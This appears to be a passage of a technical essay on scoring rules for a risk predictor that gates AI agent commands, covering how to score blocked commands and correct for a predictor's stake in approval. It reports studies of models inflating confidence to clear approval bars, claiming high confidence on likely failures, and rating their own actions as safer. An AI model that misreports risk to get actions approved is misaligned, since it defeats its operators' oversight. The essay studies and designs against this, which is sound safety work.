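Othman and Sandholm's Theorem 1 rules out a complete repair by showing that no score is strictly proper when the decision rule is deterministic. For example, suppose one predictor believes a command has a 0.30 chance of harm, another believes 0.90, and the gate blocks the command if either reports honestly. Nobody sees an outcome, so the score can depend only on the report. Honesty is strictly best for the first predictor only if a report of 0.30 scores higher than a report of 0.90, and for the second only if it scores lower, so no score can make honesty strictly best for both.

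The same argument works for a choice among many actions. Two sets of beliefs can lead to the same action and agree about its outcome, but disagree about the outcome of another action. Each report that leads to the chosen action then has the same expected score under both sets of beliefs, so the score can't make the honest report the single best one under both.

Othman and Sandholm therefore aim for a weaker property called quasi-strict properness, which requires that honesty be strictly best for the action taken and that lying about the other actions bring no gain. Boeken and colleagues similarly distinguish "observationally" correct forecasts, which are correct for actions that can occur, from "counterfactually" correct ones, which are correct for actions that can't. They find that under a deterministic rule, a proper score can never strictly reward counterfactual correctness.

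*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) made a small correction to the original definition to handle ties. Suppose an expert believes that two actions each have a 0.5 chance of success, but reports 0.4 for one and 0.5 for the other. The principal takes the second action, the report about it is honest, and the false 0.4 does not lower the expert's expected score. Chen and Kash's definition allows this because it applies only to the actions that the principal takes in response to the expert's own report.

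Theorem 1 also depends on a deterministic rule and a single predictor. Chen and Kash prove that strict properness is possible if every action always has some chance of being taken. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) recovers quasi-strict properness by making two predictors compete, although Othman and Sandholm found that traders in a market can still profit from exaggeration.

Even quasi-strict properness requires two actions to give the expert the same expected score at the boundary where the decision switches from one to the other (Theorem 2). Suppose instead that action A gives 0.05 more than action B there. An expert whose beliefs lie just on B's side can change its report slightly, get A instead, and gain almost 0.05 with almost no loss of accuracy.

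Theorem 3 adds the assumption that the score is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the reports never causes a jump in what a given outcome pays. A decision rule can then switch only where the two actions have equal chances of success. To see why, let success pay S₁ and failure S₀ at the boundary. Because the score is continuous, these amounts are the same on both sides. If A has a chance a of success and B a chance b, Theorem 2 requires

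aS₁ + (1 − a)S₀ = bS₁ + (1 − b)S₀

which simplifies to (a − b)(S₁ − S₀) = 0. So either a = b, or success and failure pay the same at that point and the outcome no longer matters to the score. The max rule meets this condition, because it switches exactly where the two chances are equal.

Finally, Theorem 6 shows that no symmetric score works with the max rule. A score is symmetric if a forecast of 0.8 followed by success scores the same as a forecast of 0.2 followed by failure. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both symmetric. Under a symmetric score, an honest expert expects the same score from an action with a 0.25 chance of success as from one with a 0.75 chance, and the lowest score from one with a 0.5 chance. The max rule works only if the expert's expected score keeps rising as the chance of success goes from 0 to 1.

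### A score that works with the max rule

Othman and Sandholm construct an asymmetric score that does rise all the way. If the expert reports a chance of success r for the action taken, the score is 2r − r² after success and −r² after failure. An expert who believes the chance is s expects

s(2r − r²) − (1 − s)r² = s² − (r − s)²

The last term is the usual penalty for misreporting. An honest report makes it zero, leaving s², which is larger for better actions. In the example, an expert who reports honestly scores 0.5² = 0.25, while one who steers the principal to the worse action scores at most 0.25² = 0.0625. The expert does best by getting the principal to take the best action and reporting its chance of success honestly.

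This score is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 if the action succeeds. The bonus outweighs the incentive to favour predictable failures. Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret every proper score of this type as a scheme that gives or sells the expert shares in the principal's project. Here the expert gets 2r shares, each of which pays 1 if the action succeeds, for a total price of r². Each share costs more than the last, so the expert keeps buying until the price of the next one reaches s. The purchase reveals what the expert thinks a share is worth, and owning shares makes the expert want the project to succeed.

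The approach has a limit when harm comes in degrees. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if the predictor also recommends the action, a proper score can strictly reward honesty about that action's expected utility but nothing else about its outcomes. Suppose a predictor recommends one of three ways to repair a database, each of which might cause a brief outage or lose customer records. The operator can strictly reward an honest report of the recommended repair's expected damage, but not of the chance that it loses the records. If the only outcomes are harm and no harm, the expected damage determines the probability of harm, so the score can strictly reward an honest report of that probability too.

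Boeken and colleagues construct another score, which gives the expert the principal's utility plus a small strictly proper score for accuracy. The accuracy term must be too small to make a worse action attractive, so the principal has to know that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ. That might be plausible for a choice between surgery and rest, but the principal can't assume it for a gate, because running a command with a 9.9% risk is almost exactly as good as blocking it.

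### Choosing the score for a blocked command

The incentive to favour predictable actions does less damage in a harm gate with a low threshold than in Othman and Sandholm's example. When the risks are below one half, the safer command is also the easier one to predict, so a command with a 5% chance of harm is more predictable than one with a 20% chance. The remaining problem is how running a command compares with blocking it, which depends on c.

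The following derivation is a worked example using the Brier score and τ = 0.10. If the predictor reports p below τ, the command runs and the expected score is the usual

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

If it reports τ or more, it gets c. A predictor that believes the risk is below τ has an honest way to make the command run, which earns −q(1 − q). If it believes the risk is above τ, the best it can do while still making the command run is to report just under τ. Setting p = τ in the formula gives the score it can approach:

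−(τ − q)² − q(1 − q) = −τ² − (1 − 2τ)q

For τ = 0.10 this is −0.01 − 0.8q.

Suppose the operator gives blocked commands a score of 0, perhaps by leaving them out of the total. A predictor that puts the risk of a deletion at 5% has an expected score of −0.0475 if it reports honestly. It gets 0 if it reports anything above 0.10, so it exaggerates the risk. It gains by exaggerating for every command that isn't certain to be harmless. The incentive is similar if the operator averages the scores over only the commands that ran, since the predictor can raise its average by getting the gate to block the commands whose outcomes it predicts with the least confidence.

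Suppose the operator sets c at −0.25 to discourage needless blocks. If the predictor estimates that a command has a 20% risk, an honest report scores −0.25. A report just under 0.10 lets the command run and has an expected score of about −0.17. The predictor therefore scores better by understating the risk, which lets through a command that the gate should have blocked.

Theorem 2 shows where to set c between these two. At the boundary, running and blocking must have the same expected score. Running a command with a risk of exactly τ earns −τ(1 − τ) under an honest report, so

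c = −τ(1 − τ) = −0.09

With this value, a predictor that believes the risk is 5% expects a score of −0.0475 from reporting honestly and −0.09 from a block, so it lets the command run. A predictor that believes the risk is 20% gets −0.09 from a block and expects about −0.17 at best from a run, so it blocks the command. Whatever the predictor believes, the command is correctly run or blocked. The table shows how other values of c shift the risk level at which commands stop running.

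| Score c for a block | Commands that run | Beliefs that lead to a report on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | only those believed harmless | between 0 and 0.10, overstated |
| −0.05 | those believed below 0.053 | 0.053 to 0.10, overstated |
| −0.09 | those believed below 0.10 | none |
| −0.25 | those believed below 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.30, understated |
| −0.81 | all those not believed certain to do harm | 0.10 to 1, understated |

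A small error in c does limited damage. If the operator sets it at −0.10 instead of −0.09, the gate allows commands that the predictor believes have a risk of up to 11.25%. Larger errors are easier to notice when c is too low than when it is too high. If c is too low, risky commands run with reports of just under 0.10, and the operator can soon see from the log that commands with a reported 9.9% risk do harm 15% or 25% of the time. If it is too high, the gate blocks harmless commands, so the log has no outcomes for them that would reveal the inflated reports.

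Chen and Kash's main theorem explains why this works and when it doesn't. For any fixed report, the expected score plotted against the belief q is a straight line. If the score rewards honesty, an honest report gets the highest expected score at every belief, so the honest score follows the upper edge of all these lines, which is always convex (its slope never decreases). Chen and Kash add a requirement, absent from ordinary scoring rules, that the honest score not depend on what the predictor believes about actions that won't be taken. For the gate, the honest score therefore follows the curve −q(1 − q) up to τ and then stays flat at c.

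Such a graph is convex only if the flat part begins where the curve ends, so c = −τ(1 − τ), and the curve is still falling at that point. The curve falls until q = 0.5 and then rises, so the method requires τ below one half. At τ = 0.7, the formula gives c = −0.21, and both kinds of misreport return. If the predictor's actual estimate is 0.5, an honest report has an expected score of −0.25, so it can score better by exaggerating the risk to get a block, which scores −0.21. If its estimate is 0.9, an honest report leads to a block and scores −0.21, so it can score better by understating the risk as just under 0.7, for an expected score of about −0.13.

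An operator who blocks only when harm is more likely than not can use Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric score instead. Restated for harm rather than success, it adds 1 to the Brier score whenever a command runs and does no harm. An honest predictor then expects (1 − q)² if the command runs, which falls as q rises from 0 to 1. The matching score for a block is (1 − τ)², or 0.09 at τ = 0.7. A predictor that puts the probability of harm at 0.5 expects 0.25 from an honest report, so it lets the command run. If it puts the probability at 0.9, it could expect at most about −0.03 from letting the command run, so it accepts the block.

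The method also works with other proper scores, but with a different value of c. For the logarithmic score at τ = 0.10, c is 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9, or about −0.325.

### Why a threshold is allowed

Theorem 3 does not forbid this, even though the gate switches between actions with unequal chances of harm (at the boundary, 10% for running a command and zero for blocking it). The theorem applies only to continuous scores, and the gate's score jumps. As the report crosses 0.10, the score for a harmful command goes from −0.81 to −0.09, because the gate now blocks it, and the score for a harmless command goes from −0.01 to −0.09. For a predictor that believes the risk is exactly 10%, the expected gain from crossing is 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072 and the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072. The expected score is therefore the same on both sides, as Theorem 2 requires.

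Chen and Kash solve an odder case in the same way. They give a quasi-strictly proper score for a principal who takes whichever action has a success probability farthest from 0.5. This rule can switch between an action with a 0.8 chance of success and one with a 0.2 chance. At the switch, the payment for success drops from 0.21 to −0.39 and the payment for failure rises from −0.39 to 0.21, but an honest expert expects 0.09 from either action.

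Boeken and colleagues propose a different repair, which removes the pull towards predictable actions altogether. Instead of scoring single outcomes, the operator collects n outcomes of the same kind of command, computes the observed harm rate f, and charges the predictor

(f − p)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1)

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation, so on average the charge equals the squared difference between the report and the true risk. An honest and accurate predictor therefore has an expected charge of zero for both risky and safe commands. The correction requires at least two outcomes for each kind of command that runs, so it could work for routine deletions but not for a one-off migration. If the gate has c = 0, the predictor no longer gains by avoiding tests, but it doesn't lose by avoiding them either. It could report 0.99 for every command and still have a charge of zero, because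 the gate would block them all.

### The side of the threshold, but not the size of the risk

With c = −0.09, a predictor that believes a command has an 11% risk has a strict incentive to report 0.10 or higher, but no incentive to choose 0.11 over 0.99, because both earn −0.09. The score therefore elicits which side of the threshold the belief is on, but elicits its exact value only when it is below the threshold.

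A more elaborate score for blocks doesn't help. Suppose the operator makes the score for a block rise slightly with the reported risk, hoping to encourage honest reports of high risk. Since a blocked command has no outcome to check the report against, a predictor that scores better by blocking will report 1, which now scores highest, whether it believes the risk is 0.11 or 0.99. The higher score also makes blocking more attractive, so the predictor will block some commands with risks below 10%.

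*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) shows when a score can elicit honest answers to a multiple-choice question about a belief. A decision often depends on only part of a belief. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether rain is likely enough, not the whole forecast. For a single probability, the answers must divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, so a score can elicit the choice between "below 0.10" and "0.10 or more". The paper also proves that the honest score must be a straight line over any set of beliefs that share a best answer. Above τ, the gate's honest score is flat, so all the beliefs there have the same best answers.

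An operator who wants only a decision may not need honest risk estimates for blocked commands, but anyone who uses the number for something else does. For example, a company might send blocked commands to a human reviewer, sorted by reported risk. The predictor gets the same score if it reports 0.11 for a likely data loss and 0.99 for a slightly doubtful deletion, so the reviewer may look at them in the wrong order. Such reports could also mislead a manager who wants to know how many more commands would run at a threshold of 0.20. The predictor might still report honestly, for instance because it learned to give honest estimates for safe commands and does the same for risky ones, but the score does nothing to correct dishonest reports on blocked commands.

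To elicit the size of the risk, the operator has to observe something about the commands that the gate would otherwise block. For example, the operator could run commands with reports from 0.10 to 0.40 on a disposable copy of the server, where harm is visible but does little damage, and block only commands with higher reports. The operator would then see the outcome of every command with a report up to 0.40. If the operator uses the Brier score for all of these commands and sets c, the fixed score for a blocked command, at −0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24, honest reports are strictly best for risks up to 0.40. For higher risks, any report above 0.40 does equally well. This works only to the extent that the copy shows the same harm as the real server.

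Another option is to have a reviewer judge each blocked command and to score the report against the verdict. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, a paper on paid advice that passes through language models, Della Penna (2026) gives the condition for this: advice should influence the decision, but "no adviser should write the answer key" for its own evaluation. A reviewer who sees the predictor's 0.99 before judging the command breaks this condition. The incentive for honesty then shrinks by at most 2Lδ, where L is how much the verdict can change the score and δ is how far the report can shift the probabilities of the verdicts. With the Brier score, L is at most 1, so if the report can shift the probability of a verdict by one percentage point, the incentive may shrink by up to 0.02. A misreport of size d worsens the predictor's expected score by only d², so misreports of up to about 0.14 could improve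 its score overall. Hiding the report from the reviewer removes this problem, but the predictor then forecasts the reviewer's opinion, which may differ from the harm the command would have caused.

### When the threshold is unknown or changes

The operator chooses τ and c separately, so it can change one without the other. Suppose the company sets τ = 0.10 and c = −0.09, then finds the gate too strict and raises τ to 0.20 without changing c. If the predictor believes a command has a 15% risk, an honest report would now let the command run, for an expected score of −0.1275. A block scores −0.09, so the predictor does better by reporting a risk above 0.20, and the gate still blocks the command. If the company instead lowers τ to 0.05, the predictor reports just under 0.05 for commands with believed risks between 5% and about 9.7%, and they still run. In both cases, commands stop running at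 a believed risk of about 10%, because c sets the effective cutoff. To change that cutoff, the company has to change c as well, to −0.16 for a threshold of 0.20 or −0.0475 for 0.05.

The predictor also may not know the threshold, perhaps because many companies use the same model with different settings. Suppose τ is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.20, and c is −0.09 in both cases. The table gives the expected scores for two beliefs.

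| Belief | Report just under 0.05 | Honest report | Report above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | −0.075 | −0.082 | −0.090 |
| 0.15 | −0.138 | −0.109 | −0.090 |

Neither predictor is honest. The one that believes 8% understates the risk to make sure that the command runs, and the one that believes 15% overstates it to make sure of a block. The picture changes if each company's c matches its own threshold, −0.0475 for the strict one and −0.16 for the lenient one:

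| Belief | Report just under 0.05 | Honest report | Report above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | −0.075 | −0.061 | −0.104 |
| 0.15 | −0.138 | −0.088 | −0.104 |

Honesty is now best for both. It is best at each threshold, so it is also best on average. Not knowing the threshold gives the predictor a reason to report exactly 0.15, and not just something above 0.05, because a command it puts at 15% has a 50% chance of running. Getting that information requires the company with the lenient threshold to run commands with a 15% risk.

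Proper scoring rules, including the Brier score, are mixtures of simple scores that each test a single threshold, as Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. For a gate, the simple score at threshold t is t − h if the command runs and 0 if it doesn't, so running the command raises the expected score only when the believed risk is below t. Adding up these scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives −(p − h)² + 1 − h, which is Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric score written in terms of harm. The full Brier score in effect tests a forecaster at every threshold, but a predictor behind one known gate is not tested at any threshold above τ.

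This assumes that the operator knows how reports lead to actions, even if the predictor doesn't. Boeken and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, the usual scores fail to reward honest reports even about the actions taken. A single score would have to work for every possible link between reports and actions, including links that lead to the hard-to-predict action whenever the forecast is right and the easy one whenever it is wrong. Under such a link, the predictor scores better with a forecast that is wrong about the action taken. A gate with a known, fixed rule avoids this result, but the problem may return if a reviewer sometimes overrules the gate for unrecorded reasons.

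### Whether models respond to the incentive

These theorems describe a predictor that finds the report with the highest expected score. Experiments on a related problem suggest that language models don't always do so. A model answering factual questions can abstain, which is like blocking an action because a fixed score replaces a test. Moon tests a rule proposed by Kalai and others, in which the prompt lists the scores as 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is above t. This rule is safer than a separate τ and c because t is both the threshold and the score for abstaining, so the two can't differ.

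Moon tested it on twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models hardly responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was correct. In the study by Kalai and others, four frontier models did abstain more as t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than a model that always abstains. So stating the score may fail to produce honest behaviour even where it should in theory, and models that become more cautious may be responding to the prompt's wording.

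Training on the score is a more direct test. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used an equivalent rule in which a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning at thresholds (τ) of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. Making the reward follow the requested threshold, instead of always using 0.75, gave no consistent gains, and neither did their other changes to the training. They point out that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of being right.

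They had more success when they left the answering model unchanged, trained a second model to estimate whether each answer was correct, and applied the threshold outside both. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own calibrated confidence, this method raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% on one dataset and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, it still did worse than never answering. Moon also tested an outside threshold, and its benefit depended on where the calibration data came from. It beat the models' own decisions at t = 0.5 when the data came from the test questions themselves, but did worse than the "I abstain" instruction at 0.75 when the data came from another set of questions.

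A gate with an explicit threshold τ already has this design, since the predictor supplies a number and a separate rule compares it with τ. But Moon and Terven and colleagues could calibrate their estimates on questions with known answers, including ones the model would have declined, while a gate's operator knows the outcomes only of commands that ran.

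## Predictors that gain from the decision

A score of −0.09 for each blocked command works when the predictor's only incentive is its score. A coding agent that reports the risk of its own commands also gains when the gate allows them, because it earns credit for finishing the task and can't finish if the gate blocks it. A monitor judged by the number of accidents gains when the gate blocks a command, since a blocked command can't cause an accident. In both cases, the operator has to outweigh the added incentive, cancel it, or get the risk report from another source.

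### An agent that wants approval

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an agent that chooses an action and reports its confidence that the action will succeed, which is 1 − p in terms of harm. The agent receives

payoff = w_C × score + w_A × (chance of approval) × R

The score is the Brier score, R is the reward for the task, and w_C and w_A are the weights on calibration and autonomy. The ratio s = w_A R / w_C is the agent's stake in approval, in units of the Brier score.

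Suppose first that the chance of approval equals the reported confidence, so an action reported at 80% runs 80% of the time. Raising the report by d lowers the expected score by d² and raises the expected gain from approval by s × d. The best choice is d = s/2, which is w_A/(2w_C) when R is 1. If the approval weight is a tenth of the calibration weight, the agent adds 0.05 to every confidence it reports. An operator who knew the stake could subtract the 0.05, except near the top of the scale, where different confidence levels are all reported as 1. But no operator would want this rule, because a command with a 50% chance of disaster would run about half the time.

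With a threshold, the agent either reports its true confidence or inflates it just enough to pass. Suppose its true confidence is 0.8 (a believed risk of 20%) and the threshold is 0.9 (τ = 0.10). If the agent reports 0.8, the gate blocks the action and the agent loses the reward s. If it reports 0.9, it gains s but loses (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 in expected score, so it benefits from inflating even if s is only 0.011. In general, an agent below the threshold inflates whenever s exceeds the square of its distance from the threshold.

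The trilemma in the title is that an agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its exact chance of success and get approval if some of the most useful actions are riskier than the gate allows. It can achieve any two of these by accepting some blocks, inflating its confidence, or choosing safer but less useful actions. This follows almost from the definitions, since a gate that approved every honest report would never block anything. The threshold formula is more informative because it gives the stake at which the agent starts inflating its confidence. The trilemma also requires each report to match the chance of success for that particular action. Calibration in the usual sense isn't enough, because an agent could be calibrated by reporting its average success rate for every action, and would get them all approved if that average met the gate's threshold.

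An operator who knows the stake can make the gate stricter. With s = 0.0025, an agent will understate a risk by up to 0.05, so the operator can lower the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05. An agent that estimates a command's risk at 8% then reports just under 5%, and the command runs. An agent that estimates the risk at 12% would have to understate it by 0.07, for a penalty of 0.0049, which is more than the stake. It therefore reports honestly, and the gate blocks the command. The gate makes the right decision on every command, but the reports are false for all commands with risks between 5% and 10%. Lovén and colleagues prove that this adjusted threshold is the best rule for the operator if every task carries the same reward.

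The adjustment stops working when s is larger than τ², because then even a threshold of zero isn't strict enough. The limit is 0.01 for τ = 0.10 and 0.0001 for τ = 0.01, so a smaller stake is enough to defeat a stricter gate. This limit is specific to the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty grows without bound as the reported risk approaches zero, so some threshold always works, but a stake of 0.5 would lower the threshold from 10% to about 0.03%.

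### The experiment with 540 configurations

Lovén and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, with 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. For each question they sampled up to 32 answers. They computed the confidence in each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the answer's words, because the model's stated confidence was useless. In an earlier run, it was exactly 1 for 93% of the selected answers. A program then used the known solution to calculate each answer's Brier score and picked the answer with the highest payoff. They tested 540 configurations, combining six sample sizes, six ratios of w_A to w_C, three bars and five random seeds.

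Without an approval reward, picking the best of 32 answers halved the average squared error compared with taking a single answer. With an approval weight four times the calibration weight, the error was 41% higher than with no approval reward. When the bar was set at 0.7, the program's choices bunched just above it. On questions where the model's real success rate was below the bar, 65.8% of the chosen answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% when the program had only one answer. Inflation rose with the approval weight and levelled off once the two weights were equal. The results for all five hypotheses were the same with two other open models, Gemma 2 and Yi, each with about 9 billion parameters.

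Choosing answers at random removed both the bunching and the effect of the approval weight, so the payoff caused them. Inflation was still concentrated on the hard questions, a fifth result that mostly reflects the models' ordinary overconfidence when they are likely to be wrong.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what models will do, because no model in it learned to inflate its reports. An outside program maximized a payoff that rewards clearing the threshold, so it chose answers that did, as the algebra implies. Lovén and colleagues leave open whether training a model on the same payoff would lead it to inflate its reports. Their theory suggests that this depends on how widely the reports vary during training. With a hard threshold, small changes to an honest report only lower the payoff, so a model that varies its reports slightly may never find the reward for clearing the threshold.

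### When blocked actions go unscored

The analysis assumes that the operator scores every report against an outcome, even when the gate rejects the action. That was possible in the experiment because a program can check a rejected answer to an arithmetic question. It isn't possible for an action such as a deletion, because a blocked deletion has no outcome to score the report against.

Suppose instead that the gate gives every blocked command the fixed score c = −0.09, and the agent still gains s when a command runs. If the agent believes the risk q is above the 0.10 threshold, it expects to earn −0.01 − 0.8q + s by reporting a risk just under the threshold, and −0.09 if the command is blocked. It therefore under-reports the risk to get the command through whenever q is below 0.10 + 1.25s.

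| Stake s | Highest believed risk that runs, every report scored | Highest believed risk that runs, blocks earn −0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 15% | 10.3% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 11.25% |
| 0.09 | 40% | 21.25% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 41.25% |

The gate makes better decisions when the operator gives blocked commands a fixed score instead of scoring them against outcomes. Suppose the agent believes a command has a 20% risk. If the operator scores everything against outcomes, an honest report has an expected score of −0.16 and an understated one −0.17, so lying lowers the expected score by only 0.01. With the fixed score, an honest report earns a certain −0.09 and an understated one still has an expected score of −0.17, so lying lowers it by 0.08. The fixed score still gives the agent no incentive to report accurately how far a risk is above the threshold.

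Only the difference between c and s affects the agent's choice. If the operator leaves blocked commands out of the total, so that c = 0, the agent uses the right cut-off for letting commands through only if its stake is exactly 0.09. At that stake, its incentive to get commands approved cancels its incentive to avoid the test.

As with a badly chosen c, an operator can detect a stake in approval from the log, but not a stake in blocks. Detecting even a stake in approval may take time, because an understatement of size Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² outcomes to detect.

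Sometimes a single agent has both motives. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. Nobody scores its reports, so only concern for its reputation deters it from misreporting. The user sees the outcome only if she delegates the task. An agent that expects to fail can claim high confidence to earn the fee, or report low confidence so that the user rejects it and never learns whether it would have failed. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-period game. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate its confidence without harming its reputation.

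They then gave a language model the agent's role and told it the true chance of success for each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Unlike in the 540-configuration experiment, the model itself chose what to report, and it couldn't have been mistaken about the odds. But its incentive came from the instructions of the game it was playing, not from training.

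### Cancelling a known stake

If an agent loses s when the gate blocks its command, the operator can offset this loss by setting c to −0.09 + s. If s is 0.05, c becomes −0.04, and the agent again lets through exactly the commands it believes are below 10%. This is a simple case of the compensation rules that the computer scientist Craig Boutilier introduced in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*.

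In Boutilier's example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park if the chance of rain is below a threshold, and otherwise to rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it. The mayor can pay the forecaster a proper score, minus the kickback whenever she rents the hall. The forecaster's total income is then the proper score, so honesty maximizes its expected value. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the expert's stake in the decision taken. The forecaster doesn't need to know the threshold, as long as the mayor promises to deduct the stake for whatever she decides. Keeping the threshold secret without compensating the forecaster weakens the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it.

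In Boutilier's model, the mayor learns whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony, so no outcomes are missing. The gate leaves the outcomes of blocked actions unobserved, so it needs the −0.09 as well as the refund.

A stake can depend on the outcome as well as the decision. Suppose a monitor loses 1 point for every accident, on top of its Brier score. It then blocks every command that it believes has a risk above about 4.6%, instead of 10%. Refunding the penalty would give the monitor 1 point after each accident, which would be hard to defend in public. The operator can get the same decisions by lowering c, the score for a blocked command. At the 10% threshold, the expected penalty for running a command is 0.10, so c should be −0.09 − 0.10 = −0.19.

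These corrections require the operator to know the stake. If the operator knows only that each of the expert's stakes falls within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying, or at most δ if the operator always uses the same point in each range, such as the middle. Under the Brier score, a lie of size d worsens the expert's expected score by d², so when the operator uses a fixed point, the lie can be no larger than √δ. This guarantee is weak, because a range of 0.01 still permits a lie of 0.10, enough to make a 20% risk look like a 10% risk.

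Boutilier notes that the operator can do better by concentrating the penalty for lying around the threshold, since a lie changes the decision only if it moves the reported risk across it. The fixed score for blocks already does this, because an honest predictor's expected score bends sharply at a risk of 10%. Misjudging the stake by 0.01 is equivalent to setting c wrong by 0.01, which moves the cut-off by only about 1.25 percentage points. The resulting mistakes do little harm, because they involve commands that are almost as good to run as to block. If an accident counts as a loss of 1, running a command with an 11.25% risk instead of blocking it loses 0.0125 on average.

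A trained model's stake is hard to determine. An operator who sets a reward of 0.05 for each finished task knows that part of the stake. But if the model has picked up a general tendency to get things done from earlier training, nobody knows what value of c to use.

### Giving the predictor a share in the result

An operator can also give the predictor a stake that matches the operator's own, such as the shares in the principal's project that Oesterheld and Conitzer describe. Suppose the operator, and a predictor with one share, each lose 1 from an accident and 0.10 from a block. The predictor then does best when exactly the commands with risks below 10% run. If it also gains 0.05 from each approval, that limit rises to 15%. With ten shares and the same gain from approval, the limit is 10.5%. Shares never fully cancel a competing interest, but a large enough holding outweighs it even when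 the operator doesn't know its size.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that, in general, no expert may gain from the project's failure, just as a firm can't let its adviser bet against its shares. The Brier score meets this condition if the gate's threshold is below one half, because every command that runs then has a reported risk below one half, and the predictor always scores better if no harm follows.

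Shares can reveal only the expected utility of the recommended action. Suppose, for example, that an outage has a utility of −10 and losing customer records has a utility of −1,000. Repair A is certain to cause an outage. Repair B has a 1% chance of losing the records and otherwise does no damage. Both repairs have an expected utility of −10, so honest reports about them must earn the same expected score. If B earned more, an expert would still recommend B when its risk was slightly above 1%, even though A would then be the better repair.

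Another report could give a 50% chance of an outage, a 0.5% chance of losing the records and a 49.5% chance of no damage. The expected cost is again 10, so this report must get the same score as the others when it is true. Because it describes an even mixture of A and B, its score when true is the average of its scores when the repair is really A and when it is really B. Neither of those can be higher than the honest score, or an expert could gain by lying, so both must equal it. An expert who recommends B can therefore halve the stated chance of losing the records and still get the same score.

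Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, determine which principals can get an honest recommendation. In their simplest example, a company choosing between solar and wind power offers one expert a percentage of the profit. The company can then follow the advice every time, without trying the other option to test the expert. They prove that a suitable payment exists exactly when a convex function can represent the principal's preferences (with a technical condition at the edges). This means a gamble between two options can never be better than both of them. Anyone who maximizes an expected value meets the condition.

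Some reasonable-sounding goals can't be represented by a convex function. Suppose an operator wants to keep the probability of the likeliest type of failure as low as possible. One action is certain to cause an outage and another is certain to leak data. Tossing a coin between them lowers the highest failure probability from 100% to 50%, so the operator prefers the coin toss to either action. No payment based on the expert's forecast and the outcome can reliably elicit the best recommendation for this operator. If the function representing a goal is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches, the expert also has to forecast the result of its recommendation honestly. An operator who wants to minimize harm can meet that condition when the only outcomes are harm and no harm. With three or more outcomes, a goal based only on expected costs generally can't meet it, which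 agrees with Oesterheld and Conitzer's result.

Giving the agent a share of the principal's utility requires the principal to measure that utility. A company can share its profits because its accountants calculate them. The operator of a gate would have to put a value on deleted work, leaked data and the delay caused by a block before paying the agent. If the operator counted only the accidents logged within a month, a forecaster scored on that log would understate damage that takes longer to appear, and an agent with shares would also recommend the actions that cause it.

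### Separating the proposer from the predictor

The simplest way to deal with an agent's stake in its own report is to have a separate predictor make the report. Lovén and colleagues propose an actor that chooses the action and a critic that reports the action's chance of success. Training rewards the critic only for calibration, so its approval weight is zero and inflated estimates earn it no extra reward. The gate in Claude Code partly follows this division, since a separate classifier judges the agent's commands.

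Even an agent with no stake in the decision can misjudge its own actions, which is a reason to use a separate predictor. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rate actions for risk or correctness. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when it appeared in a new conversation. Merely telling a model that it had written the action didn't have this effect. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself, so a test on prepared examples can make a self-monitoring agent look more reliable than it is. An operator should therefore at least ask for the risk estimate in a new context, but removing an incentive that the model acquired in training requires a critic with its own training objective.

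Lovén and colleagues compare separation with a second remedy, commitment. The operator decides in advance which actions the agent may take alone, and the agent hands all other tasks, along with any that fall short of the bar, to a trusted human or a more capable system. This preserves the value of difficult tasks, whereas separation drops the ones the critic vetoes. But commitment assumes a mechanism that forces the agent to report honestly, and Lovén and colleagues say the agent's payoff alone would not do this. Commitment therefore assumes that a predictor can stay honest, without showing how. It also needs a competent delegate, which rules out a tired reviewer who approves everything.

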